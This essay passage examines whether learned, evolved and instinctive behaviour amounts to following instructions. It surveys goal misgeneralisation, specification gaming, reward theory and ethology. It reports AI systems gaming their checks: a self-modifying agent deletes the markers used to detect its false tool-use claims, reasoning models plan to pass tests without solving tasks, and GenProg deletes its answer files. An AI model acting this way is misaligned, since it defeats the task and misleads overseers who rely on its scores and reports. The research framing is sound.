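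They then tested larger systems. They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects in photographs, with identical code and data but different seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs. They also tested the copies on severely distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the fifty networks |
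|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The spread was more than twenty times larger for pixelated pictures than for ordinary ones. It was only slightly larger for ObjectNet, but two networks from the group gave different answers on about 51% of ObjectNet photographs, compared with about 16% of ordinary ones. More data did not remove the problem. Thirty copies of a larger network, first trained on 300 million images, varied by 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

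The same thing happened in systems meant for practical use. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on images from familiar types. The group also trained a hundred versions of a language model, BERT, to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them did about equally well on the ordinary test. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and compared the results for many professions with the actual share of women in each. The correlation was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others.

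All fifty image networks met the designers' stated requirement, high accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the seed determined how each one handled pixelated pictures. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that choices people make for convenience can determine how a system behaves in use. That conclusion is more natural than saying the designers specified this behaviour too, which would mean that they set a different requirement for pixelated pictures by typing 1 instead of 2 as the seed. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for whatever behaviour is required, which in effect means writing down more of the specification. If the designers had also required 22% accuracy on pixelated pictures, for instance, only some of the fifty would have passed.

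### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a system that kept its skills in new situations but used them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. A program generated varied levels, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

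The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still got past the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Every reward in training had been for reaching both the coin and the right-hand end, so the rewards could not indicate which of the two mattered. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the network was much more likely to go for the coin.

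The network might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. To find out, the researchers let the character pass through the wall. It kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The training method also used a second component to estimate how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The same rewards had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin in one system, going right and being near the wall.

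Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and stress that it can happen even if the reward is perfectly specified. It differs from specification gaming, in which a system scores well on an objective while defeating its purpose, because the CoinRun network scored badly on its objective once the coin had moved. The line of code that gave a reward of 10 for the coin still applied in the new levels, so the network failed to meet a standard that was already in place.

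This is awkward for the claim that a machine only does what it was told. If the line of code was the designers' instruction, they told the network to get the coin, and it did something else. A defender of the claim can reply that the designers told the network only what the rewards conveyed in training. Then it did nothing contrary to what it was told, but the designers had not told it to get the coin rather than go right.

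Another of their experiments had no such standard. They rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where the red line was in its way, the network went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour evidently influenced it more than shape. The training rewards fitted a preference for colour and a preference for shape equally well, and the original task, finding a yellow line, does not settle whether a red line or a yellow gem is the better substitute.

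### How far the findings hold for newer systems

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found goal misgeneralisation again in networks trained on randomly varied grid mazes, and tested a possible remedy. Ordinary training improves the average reward, so rare cases have very little influence. Suppose the coin is worth 10 and is somewhere unusual in one level out of 10,000. A network that always runs right and misses the coin in that level still has an average reward of 9.999. The remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the network gets. Regret in the unusual level is 10, so a procedure that selects levels with high regret will keep training the network on it. Networks trained this way were more robust, though the procedure did not always find the ideal solution. The procedure must also be able to generate the unusual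 level, so somebody still has to allow for coins in unusual places.

According to *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), Kawata and colleagues showed that a transformer trained on varied data learns to look up information by its content, which works on new material, while one trained on less varied data learns a shortcut based on position, which fails on new material. The transition between the two is sharp. This fits the CoinRun result, where a small number of varied levels made a large difference, and it gives some reason to expect fewer such failures from models trained on very diverse text.

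Repeating the experiment with fifty seeds on a leading language model would be very expensive, because each seed means another full training run. The evidence for goal misgeneralisation in chatbots is also thin. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow requests, gave competent answers to questions its developers did not want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats a conjecture, made by Shah and colleagues in 2022, that the model had learned to be helpful in general because this matched what the developers wanted in nearly all of its training. That is plausible, but the replies alone cannot confirm it, because the model might have replied in the same way if the people who rated its answers had mistakenly rewarded a few of this kind.

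## When evolved or learned behaviour meets the objective and defeats its purpose

The CoinRun network scored badly on its objective once the coin had moved, but other systems score very well and still don't do what the people who wrote the objective wanted. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He hoped they would crawl or walk, and he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over. Falling turned their height into speed, and some of them somersaulted to keep moving.

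People who think that machines only do what they are told can cite this case with some confidence, because they can blame the falling on Sims's request. He asked for speed and got it. The simulator measured speed correctly, and no line of code required legs or ruled out falling. When Sims changed the scoring so that a creature had time to settle before its movement counted, falling no longer scored well and other ways of moving evolved, as one would expect if the creatures' behaviour had met his request all along.

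Wiener, who compared such machines to magic that grants wishes literally, read these failures in much the same way. He warned people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. His worst case was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) tells the story of King Midas with a genie who carries out the king's stated wish exactly.

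Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on an objective but defeats its purpose. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* notes that the common term in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, is reward hacking.

### Gaming, bugs and disobedience

Suppose Nadia tells her assistant Omar to halve the office phone bill, and he cancels the line that customers call. He has done what she said but defeated her purpose. He would have disobeyed her if he had left the bill alone because he disliked her. Disobedience requires someone who has received an instruction and acts against it. Sims's creatures had received no instruction, and they were doing well by the only standard in the code.

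A bug is an error that makes a program do something its programmer did not intend, and it can sit in the code for years without mattering. Gaming requires a search or training procedure that favours whatever scores well, and it can happen without a bug, as it did with the falling creatures. But search often finds bugs too. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The force calculation could overflow, meaning that a number too large for its storage rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does. Some controllers produced a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero, and they received a perfect score because the scoring rewarded low force.

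GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, provides two more cases. It scores each candidate program by the tests that program passes. In one experiment, researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. In another experiment, candidates scored well if their output was close to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate perfect marks.

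An objective exists both as the sentence a researcher would use to state it and as the number the code returns. The two can come apart:

| Case | Objective in words | Did the behaviour fit the words? | Did the code give a high score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling creatures | Move fast over the ground for ten seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Empty list | Output the numbers in order | Yes, since there are none | Yes |
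| Deleted files | Match the correct output | No | Yes |
| Aircraft controller | Stop the aircraft gently | No | Yes |

"It did exactly what it was told" fairly describes the falling creatures, and perhaps the empty list, but not the aircraft controller, because applying an enormous force is not stopping gently, even taken literally. Someone could argue that the real instruction was the code, including its bug. But a payroll programmer who mistypes a tax rate has written down the wrong rate, whereas Feldt never wrote that enormous forces count as zero; that followed from how the computer stores numbers.

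Rewriting the objective often helps, but the first rewrite may not be enough. Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, they toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air, scoring nearly ten times better than before.

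Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories like these, choosing the most striking of the 90 that researchers sent them. The collection therefore shows that specification gaming happens in many kinds of experiment, but not how often. Its contributors believe the most common reason evolution surprises them is probably a gap between what they meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

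### The circuit that used its chip

A solution can be strange without gaming the objective. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how Thompson tried to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He tested every candidate on a real chip whose cells a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. He used 100 cells in one corner of the chip and encoded their settings and connections in 1,800 bits. The circuit had no clock and no outside components for timing the tones. Many people thought the task impossible because a signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, while the periods of the tones are at least tens of thousands of times longer.

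Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. Leaving out two calibration constants, the score was:

score = |average output voltage for 1 kHz − average output voltage for 10 kHz|

A circuit that gives 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other scores 5, whichever tone gets the 5 volts. A circuit that always gives 5 volts scores 0. One that copies its input should also score 0, because a square wave is high half the time at either frequency. But the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so copying scored slightly above 0, and the search got stuck on circuits that did this. Before the main run, Thompson set the constants to remove that advantage, which prevented this form of specification gaming.

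The population had 50 members and the search ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for the low tone. By generation 2,800 it was low for the low tone and high for the high tone. Both arrangements scored equally under the objective. From about generation 4,100 the best circuit separated the tones without visible error.

Thompson then tested which cells contributed to the circuit's behaviour. He fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and kept each change that did not harm performance. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some of them had no chain of connections to the circuit's output, yet fixing their values made the circuit perform worse. One of these cells did not send its result to any other cell, but fixing it severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their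 neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit's behaviour fitted the words and the code, and it was also what Thompson wanted. He had deliberately dropped the rules engineers use to keep circuits understandable, so that the search could use any feature of the silicon. His circuit is awkward for the old claim because its behaviour depended instead on physical properties that its instructions did not specify. The 1,800 bits were instructions in an ordinary sense, and on paper they set which logical operation each cell should perform. But the cells were not behaving as logic gates, although nothing was broken, and a description of the logic could not explain how the circuit distinguished the tones.

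When Thompson moved the final population, unchanged, to another region of the chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population was already within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that one chip. Thompson's own report gives a wider temperature range. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range that the population had experienced, and began to make errors when he warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows. If he had needed a circuit that worked on any chip of that type, he would have had to include that in the scoring, and he proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

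### The oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell wanted a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. Engineers usually time such an oscillator with a capacitor, but he gave the search only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, explain that his first attempts failed because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so there was nothing for selection to improve. He therefore rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. If *a* is the strength of the output and *f* its average frequency, the score for frequencies above 60 hertz was:

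score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min ÷ *f*max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|)

Here *k* is a constant, and *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of twenty frequency readings taken over two milliseconds. A steady signal at 25,000 hertz scores 25,000*k* plus its strength. A signal that averages 25,000 hertz but wanders between 20,000 and 30,000 scores two thirds of 25,000*k*, plus its strength. At 60 hertz or below, only strength counts, which stopped the 50-hertz hum of the British mains from counting as oscillation.

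Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial.

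Layzell's formula measured only the circuit's output. It did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself, as an oscillator should. A longer sampling period would probably have exposed the fluctuation, but a steadier radio signal could still have passed.

The reward for strength is also a strange thing to call an instruction, because it recorded Layzell's guess about how the search would go, while another part of the formula stated what he wanted. He rewarded strength because he expected it to lead to oscillation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help to bring it about. Layzell's belief was partly right, since half the runs succeeded, but the same term also rewarded amplifiers.

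### Search with a language model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works much like the systems that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded. The user usually writes the evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) equates with the fitness function of older evolutionary systems. The user also writes a problem statement. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), this statement becomes part of the model's prompt and helps the model understand what the user intends.

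The user therefore states the goal twice, in words to the model and as a score in the selection code. Sims's creatures received no instructions in words. Even with written instructions, the score determines which programs survive. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version that compiles and ranks the new programs and returns only the top-ranked correct ones to its database. "Correct" here can only mean that a program passes the evaluator's checks.

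Goals are still hard to specify when people can state them in words. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Lehman and colleagues describe the same difficulty in an older geophysics experiment. The researchers scored underground maps by a standard criterion in the field, and the search returned maps showing heaps of jagged rock that no specialist would accept. The specialists had never written down that such heaps were impossible because it had not occurred to them that anyone would propose one.

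The Darwin Gödel Machine, described in 2025, is a programming agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on tests. Its developers also tried to reduce how often the agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score after removing the markers that the checking code used to detect such claims. This is closer to GenProg's deleted files than to the falling creatures, because the agent changed what the scoring code could detect instead of doing what the score was supposed to measure.

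### The objective as a command

Thompson's formula seems to count as an explicit instruction. A program on his desktop computer calculated it for each candidate and used the result to choose the parents of the next generation. A different formula would have led to different circuits.

However, only the search program read the formula. The circuit on the chip received just the tones. Similarly, a builder who sifts gravel through ten-millimetre holes chooses the size of the stones that fall through, but the stones are not following instructions.

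Someone who sees the objective as a command can reply that the machine is the whole system, including the search. A company can carry out a client's order for a bridge even if its welders never see the contract. That seems right, and in this sense Sims's system did what he told it to do. But people usually keep the result of a search and switch the search off, and whether the result follows the instruction is then a separate question. A fallen tower has no height left to turn into speed, so in the eleventh second it will lie on the ground, whereas something following an instruction to move fast would presumably try something else.

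The command view also has trouble when nobody wrote the objective. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* mentions that a common response to the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want is to have a system learn an approximation of the true reward. The approximation can be wrong in ways that nobody stated or noticed. Someone may have told the developers which replies they preferred, but nobody wrote the score used in training.

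### The objective as a filter

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Turner (2022) argues against the command view for reinforcement learning. In Turner's account, a reward is a signal that the training code uses to strengthen some of a trained system's tendencies, not a goal that the system receives.

To illustrate his point, suppose a network faces tests like those for the sorting program and can either attempt a repair or return an empty list. It has one weight, *w*, and the chance that it returns the empty list is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*w*), which is 50% when *w* is 0. In a simple version of the policy-gradient method, the training code raises *w* after an empty list by the reward multiplied by (1 − the chance of choosing it). A failed repair gets a reward of 0 and leaves *w* unchanged. The empty list passes, so the reward is 1 and *w* rises to 0.5, which makes the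 chance 62%. After a second empty list, *w* rises to about 0.88 and the chance to 71%.

The training code uses the reward as a multiplier in this calculation. The network does not read the reward, and nothing tells the network to get more of it. Training changes how likely the network is to return an empty list.

Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever led the robot to pick up the rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button changes it, but Turner sees no reason for it to want to press the button, since training has strengthened tidying, not an interest in buttons. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, as the right-hand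 end of the level accompanied the coin in CoinRun.

An evolved case in Lehman and colleagues' collection closely fits the filter view. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so that he could study something else. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The rates stayed level for a while, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria made the inputs random, but organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication on only some occasions. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

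Organisms that stopped replicating in Ofria's test stayed in the population, and the others did not. This may look like pretending to be dead to deceive him, but nobody had told the organisms what the test was for, or that it existed. Their behaviour existed because of his rule, as in Sellars's account of pattern-governed behaviour, but they were neither obeying nor defying it.

### Systems that use the score

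Some programs do use their rewards to choose actions. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps a table of each situation's value and repeatedly passes the value of a reward back to the situations that lead to it. Suppose a program at a junction can reach a reward of 10 in one step to the left or a reward of 100 in five steps to the right, and it discounts rewards by 10% per step. The left turn is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 and the right turn is worth 100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59, so the program turns right. The rewards are explicit information that directs the program's choices, so the command view fits this program much better than it fits the stones in a sieve.

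Turner answers that the theorems guaranteeing this result assume conditions that do not hold in the real world, where a system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. In 2023 he added a note that his essay concerns policy-gradient methods. Others think he underrated the alternatives to those methods, and *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer known as gwern argued against him that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because reward works as something closer to a goal in finished systems that themselves calculate with it and as a filter in those that do not.

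Language models raise a different problem, which Turner said in 2022 he had not yet analysed. Before reinforcement learning starts, a model has learned from a great deal of text, some of it about tests, examiners and rewards. It may therefore be able to infer from a programming task that someone will test its code, and roughly what they will check. If reasoning about how to pass those tests leads to a reward, training will strengthen that kind of reasoning, so the objective, while still a filter, can select for an interest in the objective itself.

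*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Redwood Research, 2025) states this as a general principle: we should expect a system to have motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those same motivations selected. *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) applies the principle to reward. Training could plausibly produce an interest in reward because it is a simple goal and leads to high-scoring behaviour without roundabout reasoning. The same is true of several related goals, which the essay calls fitness-seeking. These theoretical arguments show that such motivations are possible and perhaps likely, but not that any particular model has them.

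There is some direct evidence that models think about their scoring. In 2025 OpenAI reported that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, sometimes used that working to plan how to pass a programming task's tests without solving the task. Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, accepted that such a model aims at something like passing the tests. He denied that this is the same as aiming at reward, which the examples he looked at did not mention. He also objected to OpenAI's comparison with people who already want money, because a model does not start out wanting reward.

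His distinction is real, but a model that aims at passing tests will defeat the purpose of a badly written test whether or not it cares about the reward that follows. The distinction matters more after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that the same behaviour in training can come from different motivations and lead to very different results when people use the system. Suppose three models each write code that merely returns the answers a test expects. The first does so from habit, the second because it wants the test to pass, and the third because it wants the reward. If the developers remove the test but keep the reward, only the third still has a reason to look for another way to get it. The models' own explanations are weak evidence of their motivations, given how badly Claude described the way it did addition.

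Knowing how one will be scored also differs from receiving an instruction. A pupil who works out that the examiner gives more marks for longer essays may pad his essay, but nobody has told him to. His knowledge of the mark scheme guides him in a way that Thompson's formula could never guide a circuit. It also means that if his teacher has asked for a short, honest answer, he can knowingly ignore her request to earn more marks. A model that can infer its scoring and has read the user's request may be in the same position. Sims's creatures could not have been, because they had no information about their scoring or what Sims wanted.

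## Whether instinct is the carrying out of instructions

Natural selection shaped animals much as Sims's scoring shaped his creatures, and people often describe instinct as built-in programming. A spider can spin a web without ever having seen one, as if it were carrying out instructions it was born with. If instinct literally works this way, animals carry out many instructions that nobody wrote.

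### Darwin's description and Lorenz's goose

Darwin declined to define instinct in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), but he wrote that people usually call an action instinctive when an animal, especially a very young one, performs it without the experience a person would need, and when many individuals perform it in the same way, "without their knowing for what purpose it is performed". He added that none of these features is universal, and that a little judgement or reason often comes into play even in simple animals. Darwin Online's *Instinct*, which compares the book's editions, shows that he left the passage almost unchanged in 1872.

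Browne, in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, finds seven features of instinctive behaviour in Darwin's account, none of which is about whether anything instructs the animal. The behaviour is independent of experience, innate, stereotyped, typical of the species, not purposive, inherited and good for the animal.

In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology, began to treat instinctive behaviour as made up of units called fixed action patterns, which biologists could compare across species much as anatomists compare bones. Brigandt's *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* reports that Lorenz thought experience does not modify these patterns or make them more flexible.

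The standard example is the greylag goose. When an egg rolls out of the nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks the egg with her bill and pulls it back. Every greylag does this in essentially the same way, and any egg-like object outside the nest will trigger the behaviour. In one film, Lorenz snatches the egg away while a goose is pulling it in, and she keeps drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it.

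*Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (Lorenz and Tinbergen, 1938) distinguishes two parts of the goose's behaviour. A taxis is a movement that the animal steers by what it senses. As the goose pulls the egg, she moves her bill from side to side to stop it slipping off. These corrections are the taxis, and they stop when the egg has gone. The pull continues, so it needs the egg only to start.

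Mindreadings' *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online simulation, shows how a goose could keep pulling after the egg is gone without running a stored program. It models the goose as a control system, which acts to keep some sensed quantity at a set value, as a thermostat does with temperature. When the quantity suddenly disappears, the simulated movement continues, although the system contains no stored sequence of movements. The simulation doesn't prove that geese work like this, but it shows that the continued pulling is weak evidence for a stored program.

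### The digger wasp

Philosophers like the story of a digger wasp called *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the story, one experimenter did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

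Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the wasp story famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent, and Dennett used it to describe a common fear about free will, that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Both quoted the story from the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who thought any computer scientist would find the wasp's behaviour familiar. He compared it to a set of subroutines stored in a computer's permanent memory and triggered by certain input data.

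*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But when he tried wasps of the same species in another colony, they dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham then tested an American species. On the first day, their wasp rechecked her burrow after each of the first four moves, but took the grasshopper straight in after the fifth. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source reports it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

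The best test came in 1985, when Jane Brockmann put the prey of 31 wasps in 15 different positions around their burrows. Twelve wasps went back to check every time. Ten pulled the prey in before the end, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. In some related species, the wasp uses the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so she comes out head first and can grab her prey.

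Digger wasps can also be very flexible. One species keeps several nests at once and visits each in the morning without bringing food. The number of caterpillars the wasp brings later depends on what she found on that visit, even a day afterwards. Keijzer concludes that the evidence has been mixed from the start, and that nobody who has studied the question in the last hundred years would call wasp behaviour completely fixed.

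This corrects a mistake about wasps, but it doesn't show that they aren't carrying out instructions, since a programmer can instruct a program to skip the check after three failures. Endless repetition wouldn't have shown that they are carrying out instructions either, because a pendulum repeats the same movement without any.

### Genes as a program

By the 1960s biologists had found what looked more like a set of instructions in animals' DNA. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued in "Cause and Effect in Biology" (1961) that natural selection had written a program into the DNA of each species. He thought that purposive behaviour that came from an animal's genes was no more and no less purposive than the behaviour of a computer programmed to respond appropriately to its inputs. The program that Simon said people are born with would presumably be of this kind.

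In 1974 Mayr distinguished closed programs from open ones. Experience can't appreciably change a closed program, whereas an open one can incorporate information the animal acquires during its life. Birdsong provides examples of both. Males of many songbird species must hear adults sing before they can sing properly. A male brown-headed cowbird, which grows up in the nest of another species, can produce a reasonable version of his own species' song without having heard it.

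Mayr reported a case of behaviour that experience had not changed. Female sticklebacks, a kind of small fish, normally court males with red bellies. In one group of streams in Washington State, the males had been black for about 8,000 years. When researchers offered females from these streams a choice, the females still chose a red male five times out of six. They could not have learned this preference from the local males. Browne says it is very tempting to conclude that the females have inherited knowledge from ancestors whose mates were red.

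An open program leaves some details to be filled in by experience. A newly hatched gosling inherits a tendency to follow something, and what it sees in its first hours determines what it follows. It usually follows its mother, but Lorenz's goslings followed him. So the fact that an animal learns doesn't show that it lacks a program.

But Mayr used the word "program" very broadly. He defined it as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a given end, and he thought the simplest example might be the weight in a loaded die. A genome clearly contains a program in this sense, but so does a loaded die, and nobody thinks the die is following instructions.

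### Lehrman's objection

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked Lorenz's theory in 1953, before it became popular to compare instinct to a program. He agreed that inexperienced animals perform complex behaviour typical of their species, but objected that calling this behaviour innate makes it seem unnecessary to ask how it develops. He cited Zing Yang Kuo's work on chicks, which peck soon after hatching. Kuo thought that the chick's heartbeat made its head bob inside the egg, and that pecking developed from this movement.

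Lorenz's main evidence came from deprivation experiments, in which researchers raise an animal with no chance to learn a behaviour and see whether the behaviour still appears. If a bird that had never heard other birds still sang its species' usual song, Lorenz would have called the song innate. Lehrman answered that the experiment shows only that the bird did not need to hear others. It may still have needed to hear itself, or needed the right food or temperature in the egg.

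Tinbergen came to agree. In 1963 he called it "heuristically harmful" to describe behaviour as innate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*. He also accepted much of the criticism of his own model of instinct, according to Beer's *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (2020).

In 1965 Lorenz accepted that no behaviour is innate as a whole, but he still wanted to know why unlearned behaviour fits an animal's surroundings so well. People who work with their hands get calluses where their skin rubs, but ostriches hatch with calluses already in the places where their legs will press on the ground. Lorenz argued that the information about where the calluses would be needed must have come from natural selection, since the chick had no opportunity to acquire it. In his view, such information can enter an animal's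 behaviour only through natural selection or learning.

Lorenz had a good point. If Kuo's explanation were complete, it would be a lucky coincidence that the movement the heartbeat produces is also good for picking up food. But the two explanations are compatible. The heartbeat could be a step in the development of pecking, while natural selection explains why chicks that develop this way still exist.

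However, information in Lorenz's sense is not the same as an instruction. A tree's rings carry information about rainfall in past summers, but they aren't instructions for anyone. Likewise, a biologist can learn something about how ostriches sit from their calluses, but the calluses aren't instructions that the ostrich follows when it sits.

Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* argues that critics of instinct who draw on Lehrman have taken his arguments too far. Lehrman's arguments concern how behaviour develops, but biologists also want to know what produces it at the moment it occurs. A researcher can study how nerve cells make an adult toad shoot out its tongue without knowing how those cells developed. Lehrman also complained that biologists who found one mark of instinct wrongly inferred the others. Dhein replies that they can treat the other marks as hypotheses and test them.

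Dhein's best example is a 2018 study of desert ants by Wolf and colleagues. These ants measure how far they have walked both by something like counting steps and by how fast the ground moves past their eyes. The researchers made the two measurements differ, and on the way home the ants often compromised between them. To explain this, the researchers adapted a model in which Lorenz compared instinct to water building up in a tank. In their version, each measurement fills a separate tank on the way out and drains it on the way back, and when a tank is empty the ant starts looking for its nest.

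Dhein's account is a reasonable defence of instinct as a research tool. It holds that some instinctive behaviour needs only a trigger and then runs without further input, and that the animal need not be aware of what the behaviour achieves. This describes a mechanism, and it applies equally to a mousetrap. Biologists can therefore keep the concept of instinct without deciding whether the animal is carrying out instructions.

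### What genes code for

Other critics went further than Lehrman and rejected the idea that genes alone contain instructions for building an animal. Susan Oyama argued in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) that the information comes into being during development, as genes, cells and surroundings affect one another, rather than existing in the genes beforehand.

Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray made a related argument in 1994. If two animals grow up in the same conditions but have different genes, their genes carry information about how they will differ. If the genes are held constant and the conditions vary, the conditions carry information in the same sense. In many species of turtle, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female, so anyone who knows the temperature can predict the sex. If carrying information in this sense is enough to make something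 an instruction, then the temperature of the nest is also an instruction.

The usual reply is that natural selection has favoured genes because of their effects, whereas the weather was not selected for its effects on turtles. That is a real difference, but selection can favour other things for their effects too. A water flea that detects predators grows armour, and its offspring grow armour even if they detect no predators themselves. They get the information through chemical signals from their mother, not through a difference in their genes. Selection could have favoured this signalling just as it favours a gene.

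Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a more exact limit in "On the Theoretical Role of 'Genetic Coding'" (2000). He accepts that genes code for the order of the amino acids in a protein, which is a chain of these small molecules. The cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, and a structure called a ribosome moves along the copy three letters at a time, adding the amino acid that matches each group. For example, in one of the genes for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, the DNA letters GAG at a certain place give glutamic acid. If they change to GTG, the ribosome adds valine instead.

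That single change produces the sickle-cell form of haemoglobin. People who inherit it from both parents become ill, while those who inherit it from only one have some protection against malaria. The genetic code specifies only the valine. The protection is an effect of having valine there, and it depends on how red blood cells work and how the malaria parasite lives. A newspaper might call this a gene for resisting malaria, but that phrase describes an effect of the gene rather than what it encodes.

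If Godfrey-Smith is right, a cell contains something very like an explicit instruction, because a mechanism reads the form of the DNA and what it reads directs which amino acid comes next. But these instructions are not about eggs or nests. The small steps in a payroll program don't mention tax either, but they were translated from a line of code that did, whereas nobody translated a sentence about rolling eggs into a goose's proteins.

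### Whether instructions need an instructor

Another difficulty, even with GAG, is that nobody issued the instruction. Before Darwin, as Browne explains, people took the apparent intelligence of instinct as evidence that God had designed it. Fabre still believed this long after 1859. If he was right, the wasp was at least carrying out somebody's plan, whereas Mayr's program has no such author.

Suppose a landslide leaves some stones in the shape of an arrow pointing left, and a hiker follows it. He has treated the stones as an instruction, but nobody has told him to turn left. If he ends up in a bog, the arrow wasn't wrong, because it wasn't put there to show anyone the way.

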